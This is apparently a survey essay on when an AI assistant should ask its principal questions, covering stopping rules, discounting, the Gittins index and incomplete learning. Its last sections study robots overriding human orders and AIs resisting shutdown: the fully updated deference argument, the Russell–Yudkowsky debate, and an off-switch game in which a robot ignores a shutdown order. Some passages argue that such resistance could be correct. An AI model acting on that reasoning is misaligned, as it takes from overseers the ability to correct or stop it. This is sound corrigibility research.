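For Rob's two hotels, T is 10 and d is 0.1, so m is 2.42 rounded up to 3. Three good reports would bring the newer hotel exactly level, at 9/15. The expected regret from staying with the familiar hotel is 0.0195 for each remaining booking. With α = 1 and c = 2, Rob should ask if 6 < 0.0195N, that is, if more than about 308 bookings remain. With c = 50, the threshold rises to about 7,700 bookings.

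Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1, at observation costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other methods, two of which ignored the cost of observing. The heuristic didn't quite beat the best of them at either cost, but it was the most consistent across the two. Another test had six options, one with an average reward of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4, and c was 2. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret than an agent that stopped asking at a preset round. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of α than the other agent was to its stopping round.

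Tucker and colleagues later tested the heuristic on two options over 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. It stopped asking earlier than their own methods and was much more likely to settle on the wrong option. The wrong choice did little harm when the options were nearly equal or few rounds remained, but it hurt performance when the difference was large or the horizon was long.

One of their own methods stops asking when one option is clearly better or when the largest plausible difference between the options falls below a threshold proportional to (c/n)^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Without the threshold, it performed about as well when the options differed greatly, but much worse when they were close, because it kept asking which was better even though the choice hardly mattered.

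### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks involve a sequence of actions. When Rob plans a whole trip, for example, the choice of flight affects which hotels are practical. Researchers call each stage a state and each complete run of the task an episode. The agent now has to decide which states and actions to ask about, as well as when to stop asking.

Krueger and colleagues suggest asking about action a in state s this many times:

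N(s,a) = k × E × VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, and VOI is the expected gain per episode from knowing the reward for that action in that state. The constant k controls how readily the agent asks. If VOI is 0.05, c is 2 and k is 1, the agent should ask 10 times with 400 episodes left and once with 40 left.

If every plan passes through a state and takes the same action there, the value of information (VOI) is zero and the agent shouldn't ask about that state. Chess always starts from the same board, so knowing that position's value can't help a player choose a move. Similarly, Rob needn't ask what Alice thinks of an airport she must use whichever hotel he books.

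The formula can make the agent ask too much. Multiplying both sides by c gives a question budget of k × E × VOI, which at k = 1 equals everything that perfect knowledge of that reward could gain. The number of questions also grows in proportion to the remaining horizon, much faster than under the square-root rule. Recalculating VOI as answers come in reduces the problem.

Krueger and colleagues tested the formula with k = 1 over 4,096 episodes, at query costs of 1 and 10. It worked well in a long corridor that ended in a fork, because the agent didn't waste questions on the corridor. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, the agent earned more reward than one using a single query limit for all states, chosen by simulation, but it asked so many more questions that it did worse overall. It also asked relatively few questions in the early episodes, when answers would have been most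 useful. When queries were expensive, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain.

In a multi-step task, only the rewards are hidden, so the agent can learn where its actions lead without paying. It may do best to explore first and then ask about the rewards in the places that turn out to matter.

Schulze and Evans tried to calculate when to ask by using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures. An existing algorithm, BAMCP, rarely asked because its simulations mostly failed to use the answers, so asking appeared to have little benefit. Their new version, BAMCP++, learns from the answers within each simulation. In a test with two options that had success rates of 20 and 80 per cent, and a query cost of 0.5, it was close to optimal when there were more than 15 rounds.

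With 12 rounds, an ideal agent would still ask, but BAMCP++ performed below the optimum. When so few rounds remain, asking is worthwhile only if the agent makes nearly every later choice correctly. Most simulated futures contain mistakes, so BAMCP++ needs a great many simulations to find that asking is worthwhile.

Longer horizons caused a different problem. Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with the mind-changing cost heuristic and with a simple rule under which the agent asks about each action the first few times it takes that action. In "Late Fork", the only choice comes at the end of a fixed path. In "Early Fork", it comes at the start, so every later reward matters. The maximum score equals the number of episodes.

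| Task | Episodes | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost heuristic | Ask the first few times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork, 4 steps | 30 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, 4 steps | 50 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early Fork, 5 steps | 30 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 5 steps | 50 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ had the highest average with 30 episodes, but the simple rule had the highest with 50. With 50 episodes of five steps each, BAMCP++ had to plan for 250 steps, and it ran no more simulations per step than it did with 30. The simple rule wasted some questions but had longer to benefit from the useful ones.

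### Preference questions from robots

Robots often learn what people want by showing them two possible movements and asking which they prefer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives a rule for when the robot should stop asking. The robot represents the person's preferences as weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles. For each possible question, it calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights (the expected information gain) and subtracts a penalty for asking. It stops if the result is negative for every question.

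Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal if the robot's aim is to maximize information minus cost. Looking one question ahead is enough because the answers overlap, so a series of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. If no single question is worth its cost, no series is either. When the aim is a better payoff, however, several answers together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. One more good report about the newer hotel was worth nothing to Rob, but four together could change his booking.

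The rule has no term for the number of decisions left. A robot that will clear the table once asks as many questions as one that will clear it every day for ten years, unless the designers set a lower penalty for asking for the second robot. The rule also assigns value to information about preferences even when that information would never change what the robot does.

In simulations with 100 users, the rule stopped the robot's questions close to the point where total information minus cost was highest. Bıyık and colleagues also ran studies with 15 people in simulation and 12 with a real robot. Participants found questions chosen for information gain easier than those from an earlier method, which sometimes showed them two movements they couldn't tell apart. Each participant answered a fixed 30 questions, so the studies didn't test the stopping rule on people.

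A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), combines these questions with demonstrations, in which the person guides the robot through the task. It proves that the robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards. The robot then uses the same kind of stopping rule to decide when to stop asking.

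Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, measure the value of a question by how much it should improve the robot's reward during the current run, and the robot asks when this value exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, this method scored higher than two others while asking fewer questions. It gives no weight to information that won't affect the robot's actions, and it takes into account what remains of the run. But it assumes that the robot will ask no further questions during that run, and it leaves out any benefit to later runs. Myers and colleagues set the threshold by trial to get the number of questions they wanted.

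## How discounting and an uncertain end date change the stopping point

So far Rob has known how many bookings he has left. A real assistant seldom does, since Alice may change jobs next month or keep travelling for ten years. Many models of sequential choice therefore replace the fixed number N with a discount factor, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. The next booking counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times as much, and so on. These weights add up to

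1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

This sum is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, all remaining bookings together count as much as 10 bookings at full value, and with γ = 0.99, as much as 100.

A constant chance of ending produces the same weights as discounting. Suppose that after each booking, Alice has probability 1−γ of never needing another. The second booking then happens with probability γ and the third with probability γ², and the expected number of bookings is 1/(1−γ). An agent that maximizes its expected total makes the same choices in both cases.

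Stallard and colleagues give two reasons for discounting in clinical trials. One is that later benefits may be worth less, just as money received later is worth less because it could have been earning interest. The other is that a new treatment could arrive at any time and make the trial's result useless, even if every patient counts equally. In both cases, their square-root rule still holds when γ is close to 1, with 1/(1−γ) in place of N. At γ = 0.99, Rob would ask 10 questions, as he did with 100 bookings left.

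Both reasons can apply at once. If Alice values each booking at 95 per cent of the one before, and there is a 10 per cent chance after each booking that it was the last, then γ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the effective horizon is about 7. If Rob also knows there can be at most N bookings, the weights add up to (1−γ^N)/(1−γ), which is about 6.5 for γ = 0.9 and N = 10.

### One question, and an answer that comes late

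A single answer that settles Alice's taste gains Δ on every later booking, so Rob should ask if

Δ/(1−γ) > c

With Δ = 8 and c = 20, asking breaks even at γ = 0.6, where the effective horizon is 2.5 bookings. For the more confident assistant, which gains only 0.5 per booking, asking is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.975.

Now suppose Rob has to make d bookings before Alice replies. The cost stays the same, but the gain shrinks to γ^d × Δ/(1−γ). For a delay of two bookings, the gain equals the cost when 8γ² = 20(1−γ), which gives γ ≈ 0.77.

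| Bookings made before the answer arrives | Lowest γ at which asking pays | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 8.6 |

The last row shows how an uncertain end differs from a fixed one. If Rob knew that exactly nine bookings remained, an answer that arrived after ten bookings would be worthless. If he only expects about nine, there is a 29 per cent chance that the work will continue until the answer arrives. If it does, he can again expect about nine bookings, this time with the answer, and 0.29 × 8.6 × 8 is just enough to cover the 20 he paid.

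### Three kinds of end

Two assistants that both expect ten more bookings may later have to treat the same question differently because, as time passes, they learn different things about how many bookings are left.

| Bookings already made | Expected number left if the end is fixed at 10 | If the chance of ending is always 1 in 10 | If the end is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
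| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 30 | – | 10 | 40 |

When the end date is fixed, the range of beliefs at which Rob should keep asking shrinks as that date approaches, just as it did for the doctors in Anscombe's model.

If the chance that the work ends is the same after every decision, the number of decisions already made doesn't affect whether the agent should ask. An assistant that has made 30 bookings is in the same position as a new one with the same beliefs. If the assistant was right not to ask a question yesterday and has learned nothing since, it is right not to ask it today.

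Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2018), in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, worked out a case of this kind. In their model, doctors know how much two treatments differ but not which is better, and the number of patients follows an exponential distribution, the continuous version of a constant chance of ending. The best rule is to stop the trial when one treatment's total lead reaches a fixed level, however long the trial has run.

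That level depends on how many patients the doctors expect. If the better treatment is ahead by a fifth of a standard deviation per patient, then under the formula, they stop when the chance of choosing the wrong treatment falls to 17 per cent if they expect 100 patients, 2.6 per cent if they expect 1,000, and 0.25 per cent if they expect 10,000. With a richer set of possibilities, the required lead may change as evidence accumulates, because the doctors become more certain of the size of the difference, but the date itself still has no effect.

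Jobjörnsson and Christensen also consider a heavy-tailed end, using the Lomax distribution. Here the probability that the work lasts beyond u bookings is (λ/(λ+u))^ω, where λ sets the scale and ω, which must exceed 1, sets how quickly the tail thins out. If the work has already lasted t bookings, the expected number left is

(λ + t)/(ω − 1)

The expected number of bookings left grows with t, the number already made. The table uses λ = 10 and ω = 2, which makes the expected number left 10 + t. Half of such jobs end within about four bookings, while one in 121 lasts beyond a hundred. An assistant would face this kind of end if the chance of the job ending were constant but unknown. Each further booking would then be evidence that the chance is low.

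An agent with a heavy-tailed end date may therefore have reason to ask a question it was once right to drop. This is an inference from the formula, since Jobjörnsson and Christensen study a trial that stops only once. The confident assistant, for example, gains 0.5 per booking from an answer that costs 20. At the start it expects 10 bookings, so the answer is worth 5 and it shouldn't ask. After 30 bookings it expects another 40, so the answer is worth 20, equal to its cost.

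The assistant should wait even longer than that. Each booking it waits loses 0.5 but saves the 20 if the work ends in the meantime. The chance of ending is about 2/(10 + t) per booking, so the expected saving is about 40/(10 + t), and waiting is better until that falls to 0.5, at t = 70. By then the answer is worth 40. Only about one job in 64 lasts that long, so the assistant will usually never ask. If the end were fixed or the chance of ending were constant, any question worth asking later would already be worth asking now.

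These results assume that how long the work lasts doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to learn. Jobjörnsson and Christensen point out that a very good new treatment might take longer to replace. Similarly, Alice may keep an assistant longer if it books well, so asking could lengthen the horizon as well as improve the bookings.

### The Gittins index

When Rob learns about hotels by booking them, discounting makes an otherwise very hard problem tractable. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins showed that an agent can solve it by giving each option a single number, called an index, and always choosing the option with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An untried hotel's index is the sure payoff per booking that would leave Rob indifferent between taking that payoff for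 good and trying the hotel with the freedom to switch to the sure payoff later.

In symbols, the index is the highest discounted average reward that Rob can get from the hotel by choosing well when to leave it:

G = max over stopping rules of E[Σ γ^t r_t] / E[Σ γ^t]

Here r_t is the reward from stay t, and both sums run until Rob stops. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) also describes the index as the highest price worth paying for the chance to keep playing.

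Suppose that the untried hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, as before, and that one stay reveals its exact worth. Let g be the sure payoff. Trying the hotel once costs Rob g − 10 on average. If the hotel turns out better than g, he gains the difference on every later booking, which have a total weight of γ/(1−γ). The average of that difference, counting it as zero when the hotel is worse, is (60−g)²/200. The index is the g at which cost and gain are equal:

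g − 10 = (γ/(1−γ)) × (60−g)²/200

| γ | Effective horizon | Index of the untried hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 36.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 56.9 |

If Alice already has a hotel that she values at 30, Rob should try the new one only if γ is above about 0.82, an effective horizon of 5.4 bookings. His opinion of the new hotel is the same in every row. The index rises with γ because a more patient agent has more bookings in which to benefit if the hotel is better than expected, while a disappointment affects only one stay.

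The rise slows as the index approaches the hotel's highest possible value. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved a similar result for normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches the γ-quantile of that distribution. This is about μ + 2.3σ at γ = 0.99 and μ + 3.1σ at γ = 0.999, so a tenfold longer effective horizon adds less than one standard deviation.

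This links the Gittins index to the optimistic algorithms of the previous section, which pick the option with the highest plausible reward. Russo warns that the two match only when the agent is very patient. When single rewards are noisy and the horizon is short, the Gittins index accounts for how little a few trials will teach the agent, while an optimistic algorithm may keep exploring wastefully.

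An agent can also use the index to decide what to inspect first. In an example from Scully and Terenin, the agent already has an offer worth 10 and can pay 1 to inspect either of two closed boxes. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2 and box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one box, it should choose box 1, which gives an average net gain of 1, compared with 0.6 for box 2. But if it may open both, it should start with box 2, which has the higher index (13 against 12), because it can still open box 1 if box 2 is empty. Its expected payoff is then 11.4, compared with 11.3 if it starts with box 1.

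The theorem requires that the options be independent and that an option change only when the agent uses it. Alice's opinion of one hotel often helps predict her opinion of the next, so the options are often not independent. Rob's choice of whether to ask how a stay went is another difficulty, because it adds a decision within each option. Scully and Terenin discuss a related problem in which the agent may take a box without opening it. They class it among the problems for which the index still works well but is no longer exactly optimal.

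Discounting also matters in bandit problems. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) notes that with a fixed horizon and no discounting, the best policy can't be reduced to one number, or index, per option. An index adapted to the fixed horizon approximates the best policy well, but the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of rounds.

### Settling on the wrong option for good

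An agent that follows the Gittins index makes the best possible use of its information but may still use an inferior option forever, which economists call incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that doesn't know how customers respond to its prices and learns only from its sales. He showed that even if the shop chooses optimally among a finite set of prices, it may never learn which is best. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof that extends this result to discounted bandit problems in general.

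A small example shows how this happens even when observing carries no penalty. Alice enjoys half of her stays at a familiar hotel. She would enjoy 70 per cent of her stays at a new hotel if it is good, and 30 per cent if it is bad. Rob thinks the two equally likely, and Alice always tells him how a stay went. Each enjoyable stay multiplies his odds that the new hotel is good by 7/3, and each poor stay multiplies them by 3/7. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so his best rule is to keep booking the new hotel until poor stays outnumber enjoyable ones by some number m.

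If the hotel is good, the chance that poor stays ever outnumber good ones by m is (3/7)^m. We find the best m by comparing the discounted gain from a good hotel with the discounted loss from a bad one.

| γ | Best m | Belief p that the hotel is bad when Rob gives up | Chance that he is wrong to give up, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 97% | 3.3% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 99.7% | 0.26% |

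The last column follows from the one before it. Rob's beliefs are well calibrated, so if he stops whenever he is 84 per cent sure, he is wrong 16 per cent of the times he stops. Once he returns to the familiar hotel, he learns nothing more about the new one, so his belief stays at 84 per cent and he never has a reason to try it again. If the new hotel is in fact good, Alice misses an extra enjoyable stay in every five.

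The agent can't make the opposite mistake permanently. If he keeps booking a bad hotel, Alice's poor stays will eventually give him enough evidence to stop. Errors are permanent only where he has stopped collecting evidence.

The same pattern appears when questions have a cost. Suppose that Alice prefers one of two hotels by 10 per booking, and Rob can ask her questions before the first booking at a cost of 2 each. Each answer favours the right hotel three times in four. Rob should stop asking when one hotel is ahead by three answers if γ is 0.9, five if γ is 0.99, and seven if γ is 0.999. His chance of choosing the wrong hotel falls from 3.6 per cent to 0.4 per cent and then to 0.05 per cent, while the expected number of questions rises only from 5.6 to 9.9 and then to 14.

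A more patient agent asks a few more questions and makes a permanent mistake much less often. The expected loss from such mistakes remains, because the losses after each one count for longer. In the example with paid answers, it rises from 3.6 at γ = 0.9 to 4.6 at γ = 0.999. The chance of a mistake stays above zero as long as γ is below 1. Asking more questions also doesn't correct an error that all of Alice's answers share.

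The undiscounted form of the index rule, however, leads to complete learning. F. P. Kelly proved this in 1981, according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of the two-option problem. The survey lists the belief that the Gittins rule always learns incompletely among the field's myths.

### Actions that teach nothing

Rob's example has only two hotels, but an agent with a continuous range of choices can also fall into the trap, even though it could make small experiments. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved that under general conditions a discounting agent's beliefs settle down to a limit, but not necessarily to the truth. Whether the best policy learns everything depends on the problem.

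Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with two possible demand curves. At a price x between 0.5 and 1.5, the probability that a customer buys is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of all customers buy in either case, so a sale at that price gives no information about which curve is right.

A seller who thinks the second curve has probability 2/3 and looks only at the expected profit from the next customer will charge exactly 1, the most profitable price under that belief. The seller learns nothing at that price, so keeps the same belief and charges 1 again. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller forever gives up 8 or 6 per cent of the attainable profit, respectively. Harrison and colleagues credit Andrew McLennan with showing in 1984 that even the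 best policy under discounting can end up at an uninformative price.

The remedy sacrifices little when many decisions remain. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller who always keeps a minimum distance from uninformative prices finds the right demand curve exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy lose only a bounded amount of profit in total, however many customers arrive. For an assistant, the equivalent of an uninformative price is a safe choice that Alice would accept whatever her tastes are. Even a long run of such bookings is no evidence that the assistant understands her.

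### Always planning to ask tomorrow

Constant discounting keeps an agent's plans stable, since the agent weighs two future bookings against each other the same way today as it will when they arrive. Under other kinds of discounting, its plans can change as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but after 30 days have passed they prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day.

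Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if the weights it gives future rewards at each age are a constant multiple of the weights it gave rewards on the same dates at the start. A known lifetime meets this condition. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only discounting at a constant rate meets it.

A heavy-tailed end also meets the condition, as long as the agent updates on having lasted so far. With the numbers used above, the probability of lasting another u bookings is (10/(10+u))² at the start. After 30 bookings, the same curve implies a probability of (40/(40+u))². An assistant that updates this way and plans to ask after 70 bookings will do so if the work lasts. An agent that applied the starting curve afresh at every booking would be discounting hyperbolically, so its plans would change, and it may never carry out a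 plan to ask later.

Suppose Rob is biased towards the present and gives everything after the current booking half weight, with no further discounting. He has 100 bookings left. The answer gains him 8 per booking, and asking the question loses him 20. Asking now is worth −20 + 8 + 0.5 × (99 × 8) = 384 to him. Asking before the next booking is worth 0.5 × (99 × 8 − 20) = 386, so he puts it off. At the next booking, waiting again looks better by 2. He keeps planning to ask next time until three bookings are left, and then the question is no longer worth asking. By putting it off for an apparent gain of 2 each time, he gives up a total of 780.

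A planner that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can fail in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If it cares only about the current step and the next, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. With constant discounting at γ = 0.9, it would wait twice and then take the 3/4. A short planning window can also keep an agent from asking questions. If Rob looked only two bookings ahead, Rob would see a gain of 16 and a cost of 20, and wouldn't ask even with a thousand bookings left.

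Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that departs from constant discounting loses little if its weights change only slightly over time. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off the calculation at a sufficiently distant point.

An agent that knows about its bias can also plan around it by treating its future selves as other players in a game. Suppose Rob works backwards from the last booking. With four left, he is indifferent between asking and never asking, since asking is worth −12 + 12 = 0 to him. If he wouldn't ask then, he should ask with five left, wait with six, ask with seven, and so on. With 100 left, he waits once and asks at the next booking. If he would ask with four left, the pattern shifts by one and he asks immediately. Either way, he loses at most one booking's gain instead of 780. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a plan always exists, but that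 there may be more than one, as there is here. The theory doesn't determine which plan the agent should follow.

### Whose discount rate

The relevant horizon for a question is how long the answer will be useful to the person the agent serves. The agent's discount factor may have been chosen for other reasons. Designers often choose one to keep sums finite or simplify calculations, and Lattimore and Hutter describe it as a way for the controller to adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

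If Rob uses γ = 0.5 while Alice's needs correspond to γ = 0.9, he will value the answer at 16 and not ask, although it is worth 80 to her. If he uses γ = 0.99 and Alice has only two more trips, he will ask, although the answer is worth 16 and asking takes 20 in her time and patience. The chance that Rob will be replaced lowers the value of asking only if the answer is lost with him. If he leaves his successor a note about Alice's taste, the successor's bookings also count towards that value.

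Whether to discount the person's later benefits is a question about values. Anscombe's model counts each patient equally. Jobjörnsson and Christensen call this a natural starting point, but note that many models in health economics discount future benefits. An assistant would be uncertain about how much Alice cares about next year's trips compared with next week's, just as it is about her other preferences.

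Alice may also be biased towards the present herself. If she answers every question with "ask me tomorrow", an assistant that always agrees will cause the same 780 loss, while one that insists on an answer overrides what she wants now for the sake of what she will want later. We can't use her discounting to decide which assistant serves her better, because the result depends on the day we apply it.

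## How deference changes over repeated rounds

An assistant that asked before every booking in January may hardly ask at all by December. It may have learned what its employer likes, its questions may take up more of her time than the answers are worth, or too few bookings may remain for another answer to be useful. Only the last of these reasons is an effect of the horizon.

Rob asks when NΔ > c, so a change in any of the three terms can make him stop. Each booking lowers N, the number remaining. Learning lowers Δ, the gain per booking from an answer. The burden of answering, c, rises when Alice is busier. Extending Rob's job by a year would help show why he stopped. If he stopped because few bookings remained, he should start asking again. If he already knows everything relevant about her taste, Δ is zero and a longer job gives him no reason to ask. If he stopped because c was too high,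 he would ask again once answering was no burden, even with one booking left.

### Obedience falls as a robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of learning. In each round of its model, a human orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the station. Only the human knows the weights, but the robot treats every order as evidence about them. The human sometimes gives a poor order, though big mistakes are rarer than small ones.

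The robot does best by averaging over the weights that are plausible given the orders so far and taking the action that scores highest on that average. Milli and colleagues proved that this robot does at least as well, in expectation, as one that follows every order, and better if the human ever errs. As its estimate approaches the true weights, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best available. If Alice names the better hotel 90 per cent of the time, Rob ends up following 90 per cent of her orders and overriding the rest.

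Their simulations had 10 actions and 10 features, with weights and features drawn at random. Over the rounds, the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) fell towards this limit, while its reward rose above that of a blindly obedient robot. With a more error-prone human, the robot had more to gain in the long run, but the gain took longer to arrive because the human's orders were noisier evidence.

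The number of rounds left does not affect this decline. The human gives an order every round whatever the robot does, and no action affects the next round, so the robot never has to give anything up to learn. Its best action in round 50 is the same whether the game ends there or runs to round 5,000.

### When the robot's list of features is wrong

Overriding 10 per cent of Alice's orders helps her only if Rob has correctly identified her mistakes. Suppose he scores hotels only on price and distance, and Alice orders one whose price and distance are both exactly halfway between those of two other hotels. One of the other two will score at least as well whatever weights Rob tries, so he concludes that she has made a mistake. But she chose the hotel because it is quiet, and Rob doesn't take noise into account.

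Milli and colleagues tested robots whose list of features was missing some that mattered or included irrelevant ones. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot with extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it still did better than the robot that followed every order. In the long run, it earned the same reward as a robot with the correct list. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

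A robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the weights. A robot that ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most likely is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is.

The robot can use this tendency to obey the first order to check whether its list of features is incomplete. It follows the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it had ever seen. If the list is complete, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

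### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that uncertainty fails to make the robot corrigible if the robot can also foresee how much it will learn. *Problem of fully updated deference*, on the reference site Arbital, sets out the argument with an AI that considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be the right one. No single outcome scores close to the best on all three. The AI believes that people know which is right, at least in the sense that their actions tend to score well on it.

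The AI begins to favour U₁ and acts on it. Its programmers then reach for the shutdown button, which is evidence against U₁, so the AI now assigns U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. Suppose its best compromise between them would score 50 out of 100 on whichever is right, while people left to themselves would score 70. Shutting down is then better than carrying on, even though people are far from perfect at getting what they want.

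But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one, for a score near 100. This beats the 70 from shutting down if enough time remains to use what it learns. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Arbital considers convincing the AI that it can't learn which function is right, but this would remove its reason to defer. The AI defers only because it believes that people's behaviour depends on the right function, and if that is so, it can learn the function by watching them. If there is nothing to learn, the AI acts on the average of the remaining functions, as it would with a fixed goal. Planning to correct the AI's learning rule doesn't help either, because an AI that expects its present rule to lead to the right answer has the same reason to protect that rule as it would have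 to protect a goal.

Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell said that "keep observing" is itself an action, which the AI can propose and people can veto. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it might do harm, the AI has the usual reason to let people decide. He also objected that the argument assumes the AI has become certain of something terrible, which can happen only if its prior gave the truth zero probability. An AI whose estimate of human values was 0.1 per cent off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

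Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop exploring before it is certain. It stops when "information value has dropped below cost of information", and its average view of human values at that point could still be disastrously wrong. The earlier sections used the same stopping rule, but the worst result there was a hotel that Alice didn't like. The risk is greater here because the agent that stops asking also stops accepting correction.

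### Does it matter if the agent is right?

Defenders of value uncertainty also reply that an AI's refusal to shut down does harm only if the AI is mistaken. The AI refuses because it expects to serve people's true utility function better than they would without it. If that function is among the ones it considers, and its beliefs fit the evidence, it is correct, and switching it off would leave people worse off by their own standards.

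On this view, the argument from full updating combines two separate problems. The prior may leave out the truth, and developers may select AI systems for effective action rather than accurate beliefs, because well-calibrated uncertainty slows a system down. Both problems are serious, and value uncertainty may fail because of them. But neither is about deference, and more capable AI systems should make fewer factual mistakes. A bug in the code could also make an AI stubborn, but almost any approach to alignment faces that danger.

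Critics respond that setting the prior aside removes the reason for wanting corrigibility. They want a safeguard that works even if nobody manages to specify human values or a procedure that reliably learns them. They expect any prior people can write down to leave something out, or the available data to fit several accounts of human values equally well. Unlimited data on human behaviour wouldn't show which account is right, because the AI also needs a correct model of human error to infer what people want from what they do. Uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, since an AI that has learned all it can will act on whatever conclusions its prior led it to.

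Even if the critics are right, value uncertainty could still be useful as a temporary measure. An AI may not reach full updating for a long time, and cognitive science might improve models of human values quickly enough to keep each generation of AI acceptable. An AI might also learn one narrow preference well, namely that people want to be able to correct it.

Both sides agree that an AI with the right prior would resist shutdown and be right to do so. Rohin Shah, a researcher on learning from human preferences, called such a system "aligned but not corrigible" in a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should count on having the right prior. The results for robots with missing features support the critics, since a small gap in the model was enough to make obedience the better policy.

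The post also argues that an agent's caution depends on how much it expects its beliefs to change. For an agent following its own best policy, this expected change soon falls towards zero. Rob could therefore stop deferring to Alice while he still has real doubts about her taste, because he no longer expects to resolve them.

### The off-switch game over a hundred rounds

The original off-switch game ends after one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) continues the game past the first round. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of games in which a robot learns a shared goal from a human who knows it.

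The game lasts 100 rounds and has two possible actions, a and b. Action a is worth −1 to the human and b is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know this. In each round the robot can act, propose an action, do nothing, or shut itself off for good. The human can't force it to shut down.

Suppose the robot proposes action a, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that a isn't worth doing. In a one-round game, it would shut down. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose action b in the next. If the human approves, b earns 1 in each remaining round, or 99 in total, while shutting down earns 0. As long as the robot has untried actions and rounds in which to use them, it won't shut down when told to.

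The human in this game has only two replies, "go ahead" and "shut off", so "shut off" could mean either "not that" or "nothing you can do is worth doing". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. If the robot proposes a, a rational human who knows that b is worthwhile will answer "wait". If she says "shut off" instead, the robot can infer that no action is worth more than 0, so it has no reason to stay on.

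The repair requires the human, Alice, to know the value of everything Rob might still propose, including options that haven't occurred to her. If Rob thinks she has overlooked something, he can no longer treat her choice to shut him off as proof that he has nothing to offer.

Repetition also makes human error more likely. In the longer game, the robot can propose a plan covering many rounds, with different actions depending on what it hears along the way, and long plans are hard to judge. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a person who approves a good plan 90 per cent of the time and mistakenly orders a shutdown the other 10 per cent. A robot that knows about these mistakes may ignore the order. Asking only about small, simple steps would reduce the errors, but the number of questions would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

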